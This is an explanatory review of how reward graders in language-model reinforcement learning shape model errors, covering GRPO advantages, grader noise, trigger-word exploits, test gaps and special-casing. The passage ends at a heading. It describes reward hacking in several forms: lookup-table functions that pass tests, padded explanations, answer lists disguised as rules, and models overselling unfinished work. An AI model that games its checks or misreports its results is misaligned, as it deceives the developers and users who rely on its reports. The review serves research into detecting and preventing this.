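# How test-verified, model-judged and human-judged rewards shape the errors of trained language models

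## How a grader's mistakes become a model's habits

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They use it to make assistants follow instructions and, more recently, to make models better at mathematics and programming.

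The grader can be a program that runs tests, a second language model that judges the answer, or a person. The model being trained is called the policy. No grader measures exactly what the developer wants, and training uses only the grader's score, so a mistake the grader makes repeatedly can become a habit of the model. Programs, models and people make different mistakes, so the choice of grader influences which errors the model still makes after training.

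### The training loop

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update, contains a plain account of the loop. The developers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate those responses, and update the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, sets out the same loop as an algorithm. His version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

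1. Draw a batch of prompts and keep a frozen copy of the current policy.
2. Sample a group of outputs from the frozen copy for each prompt.
3. Run the grader on every output to get its reward.
4. Convert each reward into an advantage, a number that expresses how the output did compared with the rest of its group.
5. Change the parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and outputs with a negative one less probable, then go back to step 1 with the updated policy.

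The groups of attempts at each task are small. In a software-repair experiment, *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) used 16 attempts per task, half as many as in its main setting, because each attempt at repairing a real code repository requires far more resources.

The advantage is a single number for a whole output. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that GRPO applies this number to every token (word or word fragment) of the output. If an agent takes thirty-eight sensible steps and two sloppy ones, and the final result passes, all forty get the same credit.

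Most versions of the loop also include a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty restrains how far training moves the policy, but it carries no information about which outputs are wrong.

### Three graders and three tasks

The first example is a bug report about a program that crashes when it opens an empty file. The policy works as an agent in the code repository, editing files and running commands, and submits a patch. The grader then runs tests that the agent has not seen. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and check that the patch hasn't broken existing functions. Under the standard recipe, the reward is 1 if the patch passes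 every test and 0 otherwise. This is a test-verified reward, a term that also covers mathematics problems in which a program uses rules to compare the final answer with a reference answer.

No program can check an explanation of why a patient on a certain drug needs regular blood tests, so developers often have a language model judge such answers. The reward based on its judgment is called a model-judged reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward to train a policy on about 12,500 medical prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good response. The judge decided whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight.

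The last task is an ordinary request to a chatbot, such as one for advice on a job offer. Whether a reply is good depends largely on what people prefer, and a human-judged reward starts from their preferences. The classic case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt. People are too slow to rate every output from a training run, so the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which output a person would prefer, and used it to grade the outputs.

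The usual way to fit a reward model assumes that the chance that a person prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores. If A scores one point higher, the predicted chance is about 73%. Training sets the scores so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Most of the human comparisons were of outputs from earlier models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the people whose preferences the policy was supposed to satisfy had mostly not read the kind of output it was now producing. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training with human feedback, calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the model approximates a set of ratings, which only partly capture what people want. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement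 Learning from Human Feedback*, discusses direct preference optimization and its relatives, which avoid the reward model by adjusting the policy on the preference data itself.

Commercial developers mix these graders. OpenAI describes combining reward signals from a variety of sources and weighting each one, so a deployed model seldom shows the effect of one grader alone. The mechanisms are easiest to see in experiments that use a single grader.

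### What counts as a grader's mistake

A grader's score is mistaken when it differs from the intended reward, which is the score the output would get if the grader judged it on what the developer actually wants. Nobody can compute the intended reward in general, or developers would train on it directly. Researchers estimate it with more tests, stronger judges or careful experts.

A false positive is a wrong output that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. A patch that passes all the tests but crashes on a type of file they don't cover is a false positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, gives an example of a false negative, in which a rule that compares answers character by character rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi add that developers must choose what they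 intend to reward. A correct final answer that rests on faulty reasoning is a success if the developer cares only about answers, and a false positive if the reasoning matters too.

Papers use "false-positive rate" for two different fractions, so published figures need careful reading. Gupta and Joshi define it as the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues report 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini as a judge of medical rubrics, measured against a panel of stronger models. That figure is a share of all the judge's decisions, because it adds up to 100% with their figures for agreement (82.9%) and false negatives (6.8%). If the panel found 40% of the criteria unmet, for instance, the judge would have wrongly credited about a quarter of those.

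Some graders give scores on a scale instead of a yes or a no. For these scores, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy gap, the intended reward minus the actual one. When the gap is negative, the grader has scored the output too high, which has the same effect in training as a false positive.

A grader's blind spot is the set of wrong outputs it accepts. It accepts some because it checks the right thing badly. For example, a medical rubric might require the response to name a drug's main risk and the symptoms to watch for, and the judge might give credit when only the risk appears. It accepts others because it never checks for the error at all. If no criterion concerns false statements, a response can meet the whole rubric and contain several. Mahmoud and colleagues separate these two sources in their experiments. A better judge can fix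 only the first. Tests have the same two weaknesses. A test may check the crash on empty files too loosely, and no ordinary test checks whether another programmer could understand the patch.

Wang and colleagues explain blind spots as a result of compression. A grader reduces everything that matters about an output to one number, so outputs that differ in important ways can get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one can both score 1, and the reward then provides no way to distinguish a policy that fabricates proofs from one that writes valid ones.

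A success-mimicking error is a failed output that the grader scores as a success, whether or not the model represents any aim to deceive. The grader's verdict on such an output is a false positive. In programming, one such error is special-casing, where code returns the expected result for the tested inputs instead of computing it. A model's error profile is the kinds and frequencies of errors that remain after training against a given grader.

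### A worked example

In GRPO the advantage of output *i* is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the policy produces eight patches for the empty-file bug. Two are correct, one is wrong but passes the tests, and five are wrong and fail. The three passing patches get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0, so the mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each passing patch has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each failing patch has an advantage of (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77.

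| Patches | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage under a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| Wrong but accepted | 1 | 1 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Wrong and rejected | 5 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

The wrong patch gets as much reinforcement as the correct ones. A perfect grader would have penalized it along with the other five wrong patches. The mistake also weakens the reinforcement of the correct patches, because their advantage falls from +1.73 to +1.29 when a third patch shares the top score.

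Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +0.625 and −0.375. The wrong patch still gets the same advantage as the correct ones. The objective that Shen and colleagues give also averages the policy update over the length of each output, so a short patch is reinforced more strongly per token than a long one with the same advantage. If the wrong patch is the shortest of the three, its tokens are reinforced more than those of the correct patches.

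A single false positive has a larger effect on hard tasks, where fewer outputs are accepted. Mroueh shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, an accepted output's advantage is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the accepted share of the group. If the policy had found no correct patch, the wrong one would have been the only accepted output among eight, with an advantage of about +2.65, roughly twice as much as before. A false negative penalizes a correct patch. If the tests accept only one of two correct patches and reject everything else, the other correct patch gets an advantage of −0.38, the same as the broken patches. When all eight outputs receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

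One round of this changes little, but training runs for many rounds. Mroueh proves that, in an idealized version of GRPO, this process raises the policy's probability of success, defined as a reward of 1, above the reference model's. Gupta and Joshi conclude from this that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

Mroueh's formulas also give a rough estimate of how training changes the mix of patches in the example. In his idealized solution, training multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so correct patches and wrong patches that pass keep their original two-to-one ratio as both become more common. Suppose the eight patches reflect the policy's real tendencies on this task, and training raises the accepted share from 37.5% to 96%. Correct patches then rise from 25% to 64% of the total, wrong patches that pass rise from 12.5%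 to 32%, and wrong patches that fail drop from 62.5% to 4%.

The model has become much better at the task, but it also makes different kinds of errors. Before training, the tests caught five of every six wrong patches. After training, the same tests catch only one in nine. A developer who looked only at the reward would see a 96% success rate, when only 64% of the patches are correct.

In real training, however, the same parameters serve thousands of tasks, so a trick that works on many of them can spread faster than a correct solution that works on one, and a lucky pass that the policy cannot reproduce may never spread. The two-to-one ratio comes from the idealized mathematics, but the shift towards errors that the grader accepts does not depend on that ratio.

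The usual check for bad training would also miss the problem. Developers guard against overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples, by measuring performance on examples they have held back. Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization, in which the model improves at what the grader measures, even on new examples, but drifts from what the developer wanted. The model would therefore get the same misleadingly high 96% on held-back tasks with the same kind of tests.

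### Why no intent is needed

This calculation does not include the model's goals, beliefs or plans. The wrong patch gets a reward of 1 and leads to the same update whether it came from an honest mistake, an incomplete understanding of a library or a deliberate attempt to fool the tests.

In an old experiment with a system much simpler than a language model, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race, but the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could collect a high score without finishing the course. The agent had no concept of a race, and training had strengthened the movements that scored. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes behaviour of this kind to a misspecified task rather than to any flaw in the learning algorithm.

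Language models are a harder case because they can represent the fact that they are being graded. Researchers often call errors that mimic success "reward hacking", which suggests that the model is trying to get reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about the family of algorithms discussed here, argues against assuming this, because training on reward does not generally produce a policy that pursues reward. It also allows that an agent can, in a sense, be a reward optimizer without explicitly representing reward.

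None of this rules out intent, since a model that reasons about its grader and a model with a bad habit can submit the same patch and get the same score. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell unfinished work and play down problems, and calls this "apparent-success-seeking". Its author worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult tasks, suspects a mix of learned drives and heuristics more than deliberate sabotage, and puts most of the blame on how developers grade work that is hard to check. That is one experienced user's guess, but the misleading reports are a problem under either explanation.

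## Which grader mistakes a model learns to exploit

In the worked example, a wrong patch that passed the tests got as much reinforcement as a correct one. Whether the policy learns to repeat the mistake depends on why the patch passed. Suppose that before training, two graders each accept 20% of the wrong patches for the empty-file bug. The first has a flaky test that sometimes reports success whatever the code does. The second accepts any patch that catches the error and silently returns nothing, as one in five of the wrong patches does. The policy can't learn to trigger the flaky test's false passes, because they don't depend on the code. But it can learn to silence errors, and once it does so in every patch, the second grader accepts them all.

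*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a grader's error random if it depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the question or the output, such as a keyword. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can find and reproduce whatever triggers it. The main finding of Gupta and Joshi's survey is that the kind of error matters more for training than the error rate does.

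### Random errors and the index J

Random errors are the simpler case. Let *a* be the false-positive rate, as a share of wrong outputs, and *b* the false-negative rate, as a share of correct ones. With rewards of 0 and 1, a wrong output earns *a* on average and a correct one earns 1 − *b*. The difference is Youden's index, J:

$$J = (1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

A grader that accepts 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones gives wrong outputs an average reward of 0.2 and correct ones 0.9, so J, the difference between the two, is 0.7. The 0.2 that wrong outputs receive does no harm in itself, because subtracting the group's average cancels any reward that all outputs receive equally. The remaining signal still favors correct outputs, but it is weaker than a perfect grader's.

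In the worked example, two of the eight patches were correct. This grader would accept three on average, 1.8 correct and 1.2 wrong. The advantage of a correct patch would exceed that of a wrong one by about 0.7/0.484 ≈ 1.45, compared with 2.31 under a perfect grader.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used an idealized model of GRPO to study how grader noise affects a whole training run. The outcome depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, the probability of a wrong output falls towards zero, and noise only slows the fall. They estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If J is negative, wrong outputs come to dominate.

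They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python tasks and flipped the true test results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation tasks on the first attempt.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
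| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Even a grader that rejected 70% of the correct programs improved the model. At the same J, false positives harmed training more than false negatives did. The runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they don't show whether the models trained with noisy graders would eventually have caught up. In theory, they would not have done so under the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Grader noise weakens the reward signal relative to that penalty, so the policy settles with more errors than it would have under a perfect grader.

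J is an average over the outputs the policy currently produces. Relying on that average is safe for a flaky test, whose error rate stays the same whatever the policy does. But the second grader in the opening example starts with a false-positive rate of 20%, and training pushes that rate towards 100%.

### Errors with a trigger

Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in an otherwise perfect grader and used it to train the small model Qwen3-1.7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The model reached 85.6% accuracy when trained with no grader errors and 82.2% when the grader accepted a random half of all wrong answers. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the grader accepted any output containing the word "python", and reached only 64.3% when it accepted any output that opened with "Certainly".

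J does not predict that collapse. These triggers never caused the grader to reject a correct answer, so J equaled 1 minus the false-positive rate and could not go below zero. A run could also collapse after starting with J close to 1, when the false-positive rate was very low.

The collapse makes more sense when we compare how often each way of answering earned a point. The models solved about a fifth of the problems when training began, so an ordinary attempt earned a point about one time in five, while an attempt with the trigger always earned one. Under the "python" grader, the models wrote Python-like code and put an arbitrary number where the program's output would go. Under the "Certainly" grader, they opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Their progress stalled because nearly every output now scored 1, so most groups had no differences in reward to learn from.

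To measure this contrast, the researchers defined a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would get from a perfect grader. It is positive if the trigger tends to come with correct work. They then trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
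|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The model trained with "reason step by" ended up repeating its prompt over and over. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with incorrect work but only half as common, and the model trained with it learned to do the sums without using the phrase. Training with either of the two phrases associated with correct work led to a plateau.

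Gupta and Joshi summarize the result by saying that damage follows conditional advantage times initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but don't give this formula. It fits these four phrases as a rule of thumb if the product's size and sign are considered separately. The harmless phrase has the smallest product in absolute value, and of the other three, only the one with a negative product collapsed.

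Whether a model exploits a grader's mistake also depends on how consistently the grader makes it. When "python" earned the false reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect grader. When it earned the reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. A likely reason is that once a model can solve more than half the problems, solving them earns more reward on average than a trick that works half the time.

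Another of their experiments shows that a grader with a lower error rate can produce worse models. One grader accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value. A second accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer false positives at the start, but the models trained with it were worse. The researchers suggest that the one-sided grader pushed the models into systematic over- or underestimates.

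Systematic false negatives did much less damage. One grader rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual, but later than it otherwise would have. The other model, OLMo3-7B, kept writing in English but added repetitive words that confused the language detector.

All these faults were artificial and the task was simple, although the same patterns appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model. Theory also supports the role of initial frequency. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified policy that wrong rewards hardly affect training if they fall on outputs the policy rarely produces at first, though this guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer. They also show that a policy can get stuck on mediocre outputs it already produces often,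 and that a grader that mistakenly scores those too low can steer it towards better ones.

### Padding, saturation and dilution

Egashira and colleagues could explain their results because they had planted the triggers, but a developer with a real grader knows neither the triggers nor the intended reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) builds a task in which the intended reward is computable and tests whether inspecting the grader alone can predict what training will do.

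In this task, access rules allow or block an action, such as an AI agent's use of a tool, based on ten features of the situation, including the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program, the exact oracle, can go through all of them and list every minimal set of features that settles a given decision. Its score for an explanation, which the researchers call faithfulness, is high when the explanation cites the features that matter and few others.

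The researchers then made seven degraded graders, each with one realistic fault. Before any training, they measured the selection error of most of them on explanations of known quality. Selection error is the probability that a grader scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half, so choosing at random would give 0.5. They measured the language-model judge in the same way, but on the training tasks.

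Finally, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each grader for 150 steps while the oracle scored every output. The model's true score at the start was 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

| Grader | Fault | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
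| Recall-only | Checks only that the true reasons are among the cited features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Noisy reading, 5% | Misreads at random which features the model cited | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Noisy reading, 15% | Same | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy reading, 30% | Same | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
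| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.023 or 0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model reads which features the explanation cites | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency and recall-only graders don't deduct anything for irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision. At the end of the first sufficiency run, the grader's score on new cases was 0.940, while true faithfulness had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

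Every output already named the right decision, so the outcome-only grader scored almost all of them 1, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. This grader had by far the worst selection error, but it harmed the model less than the sufficiency grader did because it had so little influence on training.

Noise weakened the training signal, and at noise levels of 15% and above the model ended below its starting point, about as low as under the padding graders. A developer would at least have noticed the problem, because the noisy graders' own scores were also low (0.456 in training at the 30% level), whereas the score under the sufficiency grader was nearly perfect.

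The last three graders did little or no harm. The grader with outdated rules gave scores that were far too low. In one run it gave 0.458, when the true score was 0.840 at the end of training. But it still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO needs little more than the ranking.

The language-model judge also belongs to this group. Its run ended at 0.865, about level with the average of 0.871 under the exact oracle. The researchers had informally expected the model to exploit the judge because the judge's early scores were too generous, but its low selection error suggested that the model would not. This result comes from one run with one judge, whose task was much easier than deciding whether a medical answer is good. The judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program then calculated the score.

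The researchers derived a rough rule from these runs: damage grows with the selection error multiplied by the share of training steps that still carry a signal. When that product was equal, optimistic graders, which score outputs too high on average, did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. The researchers attribute this to optimistic graders rewarding some bad behaviour that the policy can move towards, while pessimistic ones mostly waste good examples.

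When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, the effects had the same direction but different sizes. The sufficiency grader lowered the true score by about 0.22 points in the original runs and by 0.02 to 0.10 in ten repeats, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters, and all the damage figures come from one family of tasks. They tried a second family, based on 14 real access policies, but it was so easy that the models often had nothing to learn, even from the exact oracle. The selection-error test is therefore promising, but nobody has yet shown that it works for large models or ordinary tasks.

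### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Researchers disagree about whether imperfect graders are good enough or their errors are destructive. Much of the disagreement comes from studying different kinds of error.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems and inverted every test result for a random share of the groups. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the model finished within one point of a run without inversions, and at 30% within about two, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Inverting a group flips the sign of its advantages, so at 20% the average signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its full strength, which is also the value of J. The researchers drew the errors at random each time a problem came up, so the policy had nothing to exploit. Plesner and colleagues note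 that this does not model persistent blind spots. Random errors did more harm when they affected individual programs or tests instead of whole groups, lowering the best score by roughly four points at a rate of 10%.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that a model trained on mathematics with entirely wrong answer keys scored 9 points lower on the benchmark MATH-500 than one trained with correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded for any answer in the right format. An earlier study had reported that models learn almost as well from wrong keys as from correct ones, but at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right, and Zhu and Kang removed these before training. They also corrected human errors in a set of database queries, 62% of which were faulty. Training on the uncorrected set gave between 5% and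 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one.

The index J helps to explain why a wrong answer key does more harm than a flaky test. When the key to a question is wrong, the grader rejects every correct answer and always accepts one wrong answer. J is therefore negative for that question, even if its average over the dataset is well above zero. The damage stays limited because memorizing a wrong answer to one problem doesn't help on others, unlike "python", which worked on every problem.

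Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two camps in much the same way. They classify wrong answer keys as systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger at will. In their account, such errors lower accuracy gradually or do little harm. They also include incomplete tests in this group, citing *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), in which false positives from weak tests did not multiply during training.

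Language-model judges are harder to classify, because nobody knows in advance whether a policy can exploit their errors. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with judges that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then got worse while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. This looks like exploitation, but the result comes from a single run, and the researchers did not identify a trick that the policy used.

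*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), a later study of medical, legal and financial questions, compared judges by how well they agreed with three frontier models. The inexpensive judge Gemma 4 26B scored 0.76 for agreement on hard medical questions and trained some of the best policies. Qwen3 8B agreed about equally well, but training against it made the policy worse than it was before training. The same frontier models also graded the final policies, so any blind spot they share with the cheap judges would not show up in these results.

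The effect of grader errors depends on the model as well as on the type of error, because models differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which Qwen2.5-7B still learned well when 40% of the rewards were flipped, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answer keys with each model's most common wrong answer and found a similar split. Qwen models still improved on new problems, whereas Llama models scored well in training and poorly afterwards. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a model's tolerance depends on how good it is at the task before training.

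Some of Qwen's apparent tolerance of grader errors may not be real. Random rewards have a J of zero, so a model should learn nothing from them, yet in one study they raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the benchmark, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

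## Errors that pass tests and answer checks

Researchers deliberately introduced most of the grader errors described so far, but ordinary test suites and answer checks also have faults. A policy can pass them in several ways without solving the task. The most passive way is to write code that fails only on untested inputs. A policy can also build its code around the tested inputs, copy a fix from somewhere else, or change the tests.

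*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, distinguishes ordinary false positives from reward hacking. Ordinary false positives come from defects in the tests, such as missing cases. Reward hacking, as the team uses the term, comes from an agent that actively exploits leaked information or the grading setup. The distinction matters for prevention because better tests can cover a missing case but can't stop an agent from downloading the answer.

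### Gaps in the tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the grader runs three tests:

```python
assert median([5]) == 5
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([9, 7, 8, 1, 2]) == 7
```

A policy might write this:

```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

A model's median function sorts the list and returns the middle element, which is right for every list of odd length. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3 instead of 2.5. All three tests use lists of odd length, so the function gets full reward.

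Frontier models make the same kind of mistake on much larger tasks. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that was supposed to let a programming language assign values to a list in reverse order. When a program reversed a list into itself, the patch overwrote the list while still reading from it and gave the wrong result. The benchmark's tests missed this error because they only assigned values from a separate list.

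Yao and colleagues looked for such mistakes in 4,487 passing runs from five coding benchmarks, by models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each run, an agent broke the task description into separate requirements and wrote new tests for any that the code seemed to violate. It kept a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. A second agent then threw out tests for behaviour that the task description didn't call for. The code failed at least one of the remaining tests in 34.4% of the runs.

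The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects that professional developers had screened. It was 43.5% on DeepSWE, even though its tests were handwritten to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from existing projects.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reached a far lower figure for DeepSWE. He ran 1,344 passing patches side by side with the reference solutions, and 542 behaved differently on something the instructions covered. After several rounds of review by language models, he counted only 12 patches as wrong, or 0.9% of the 1,344. His count is stricter than that of Yao and colleagues, who searched each run more thoroughly and included requirements that the task only implied. Rajan counted only clear violations of stated requirements and calls his figure a lower bound. No person labelled the cases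 in his audit, and the verdicts in the audit by Yao and colleagues came from agents and executed tests.

For a trained model, it matters more how often wrong code earned a reward in training. Rajan examined the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent trained to imitate successful runs. The developers had kept each run because its patch passed the tests, so the tests served as the grader even though this wasn't reinforcement learning. Of the 873 patches he executed, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewer judged about a third of these, or 6.9% of the total, to be wrong fixes, and the rest to be mostly harmless variations. Two other training sets had rates of 5.4% and 2.3%.

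Some of the wrong fixes were serious. After one of them, a login service no longer required encrypted connections or checked signatures. In two cases from the third set, the tests covered only unrelated changes that the original developers had made at the same time, so a patch that did nothing about the reported bug would have earned full reward.

### Special-casing

The median function above was an incomplete attempt at the task. This one doesn't attempt it at all:

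```python
def median(xs):
    answers = {(5,): 5, (3, 1, 2): 2, (9, 7, 8, 1, 2): 7}
    return answers.get(tuple(xs), 0)
```

Another function looks up the three tested lists in a table and returns 0 for everything else. It passes all three tests but returns 0 for [4, 6, 5], where the earlier function correctly returns 5. Both functions receive the same reward as a correct one, although the earlier function works on all lists of odd length and the table lookup works on almost no lists.

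Rajan found the same pattern in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B. One patch skipped a comparison whenever the input was the exact path used in the test. Another checked for the test's random-number settings and returned answers from a precomputed table.

To find out how many tasks allow such patches, he gave language models a bug report from SWE-bench Verified, the tests and part of the reference patch, and asked them to write a patch that would pass the tests without solving the problem. He counted a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference patch. Some of these differences could be legitimate alternatives, so he also reported a stricter count that included only differences on inputs the bug report mentions.

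| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of this audit gave a rate of about 28.5% (14 of 49 tasks), which Gupta and Joshi's survey repeats as the share of tasks that accept a known-incorrect patch. On three of the 14, only the correct fix passed, so Rajan lowered the count to 11, or 22.4%. The 49 tasks come from just two of the benchmark's twelve code repositories.

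The last row is closest to training conditions, because a policy in training doesn't see the reference patch. But these models were told to cheat, so the table shows how often cheating can pass the tests, not how often a policy would cheat unprompted. The first two rows also show that how often a test suite can be hacked depends on the model. Sonnet 5.5 got past the tests on more than half of the tasks, while Sonnet 4 got past the same tests on fewer than half.

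Carefully repairing a benchmark doesn't remove the problem either. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a version of another benchmark in which the maintainers repaired or discarded hundreds of tasks. Rajan's attacker still found a hack on 23 of the 100 tasks he sampled. One of its patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

Special-casing also occurs outside software. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, including which ones go east, and the model has to find the rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The grader checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east", instead of finding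 a general rule.

To catch such lists, the researchers checked every answer a second time after renaming all the trains and cars. "Red cars go east" still works under the new names, while "train 0 goes east" fails because there is no longer a train 0. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check but failed the second.

GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Olmo 3, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning with test-verified rewards, all produced shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the researchers classify as trained without such rewards, produced none. Harder puzzles led to more shortcuts, with 40 in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. More reasoning also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

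These models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so comparing them doesn't by itself show that the grader was responsible. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model with the same recipe and changed only the grader. With the ordinary check, a gap between the reward and the score on renamed puzzles opened midway through training and kept growing. The gap stayed near zero with a grader that used the renamed puzzles. This is unusually direct evidence that a weakness in a grader can produce a particular error, although it comes from only one family of puzzles.

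Some answers disguised the list as a rule. In one, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or any of several other cars, each named individually. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have created pressure to conceal the shortcut. However, plain lists passed the same check, so the disguise brought no extra reward here, and the instruction to write a rule may be enough to explain the disguise.

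### Looking up the fix

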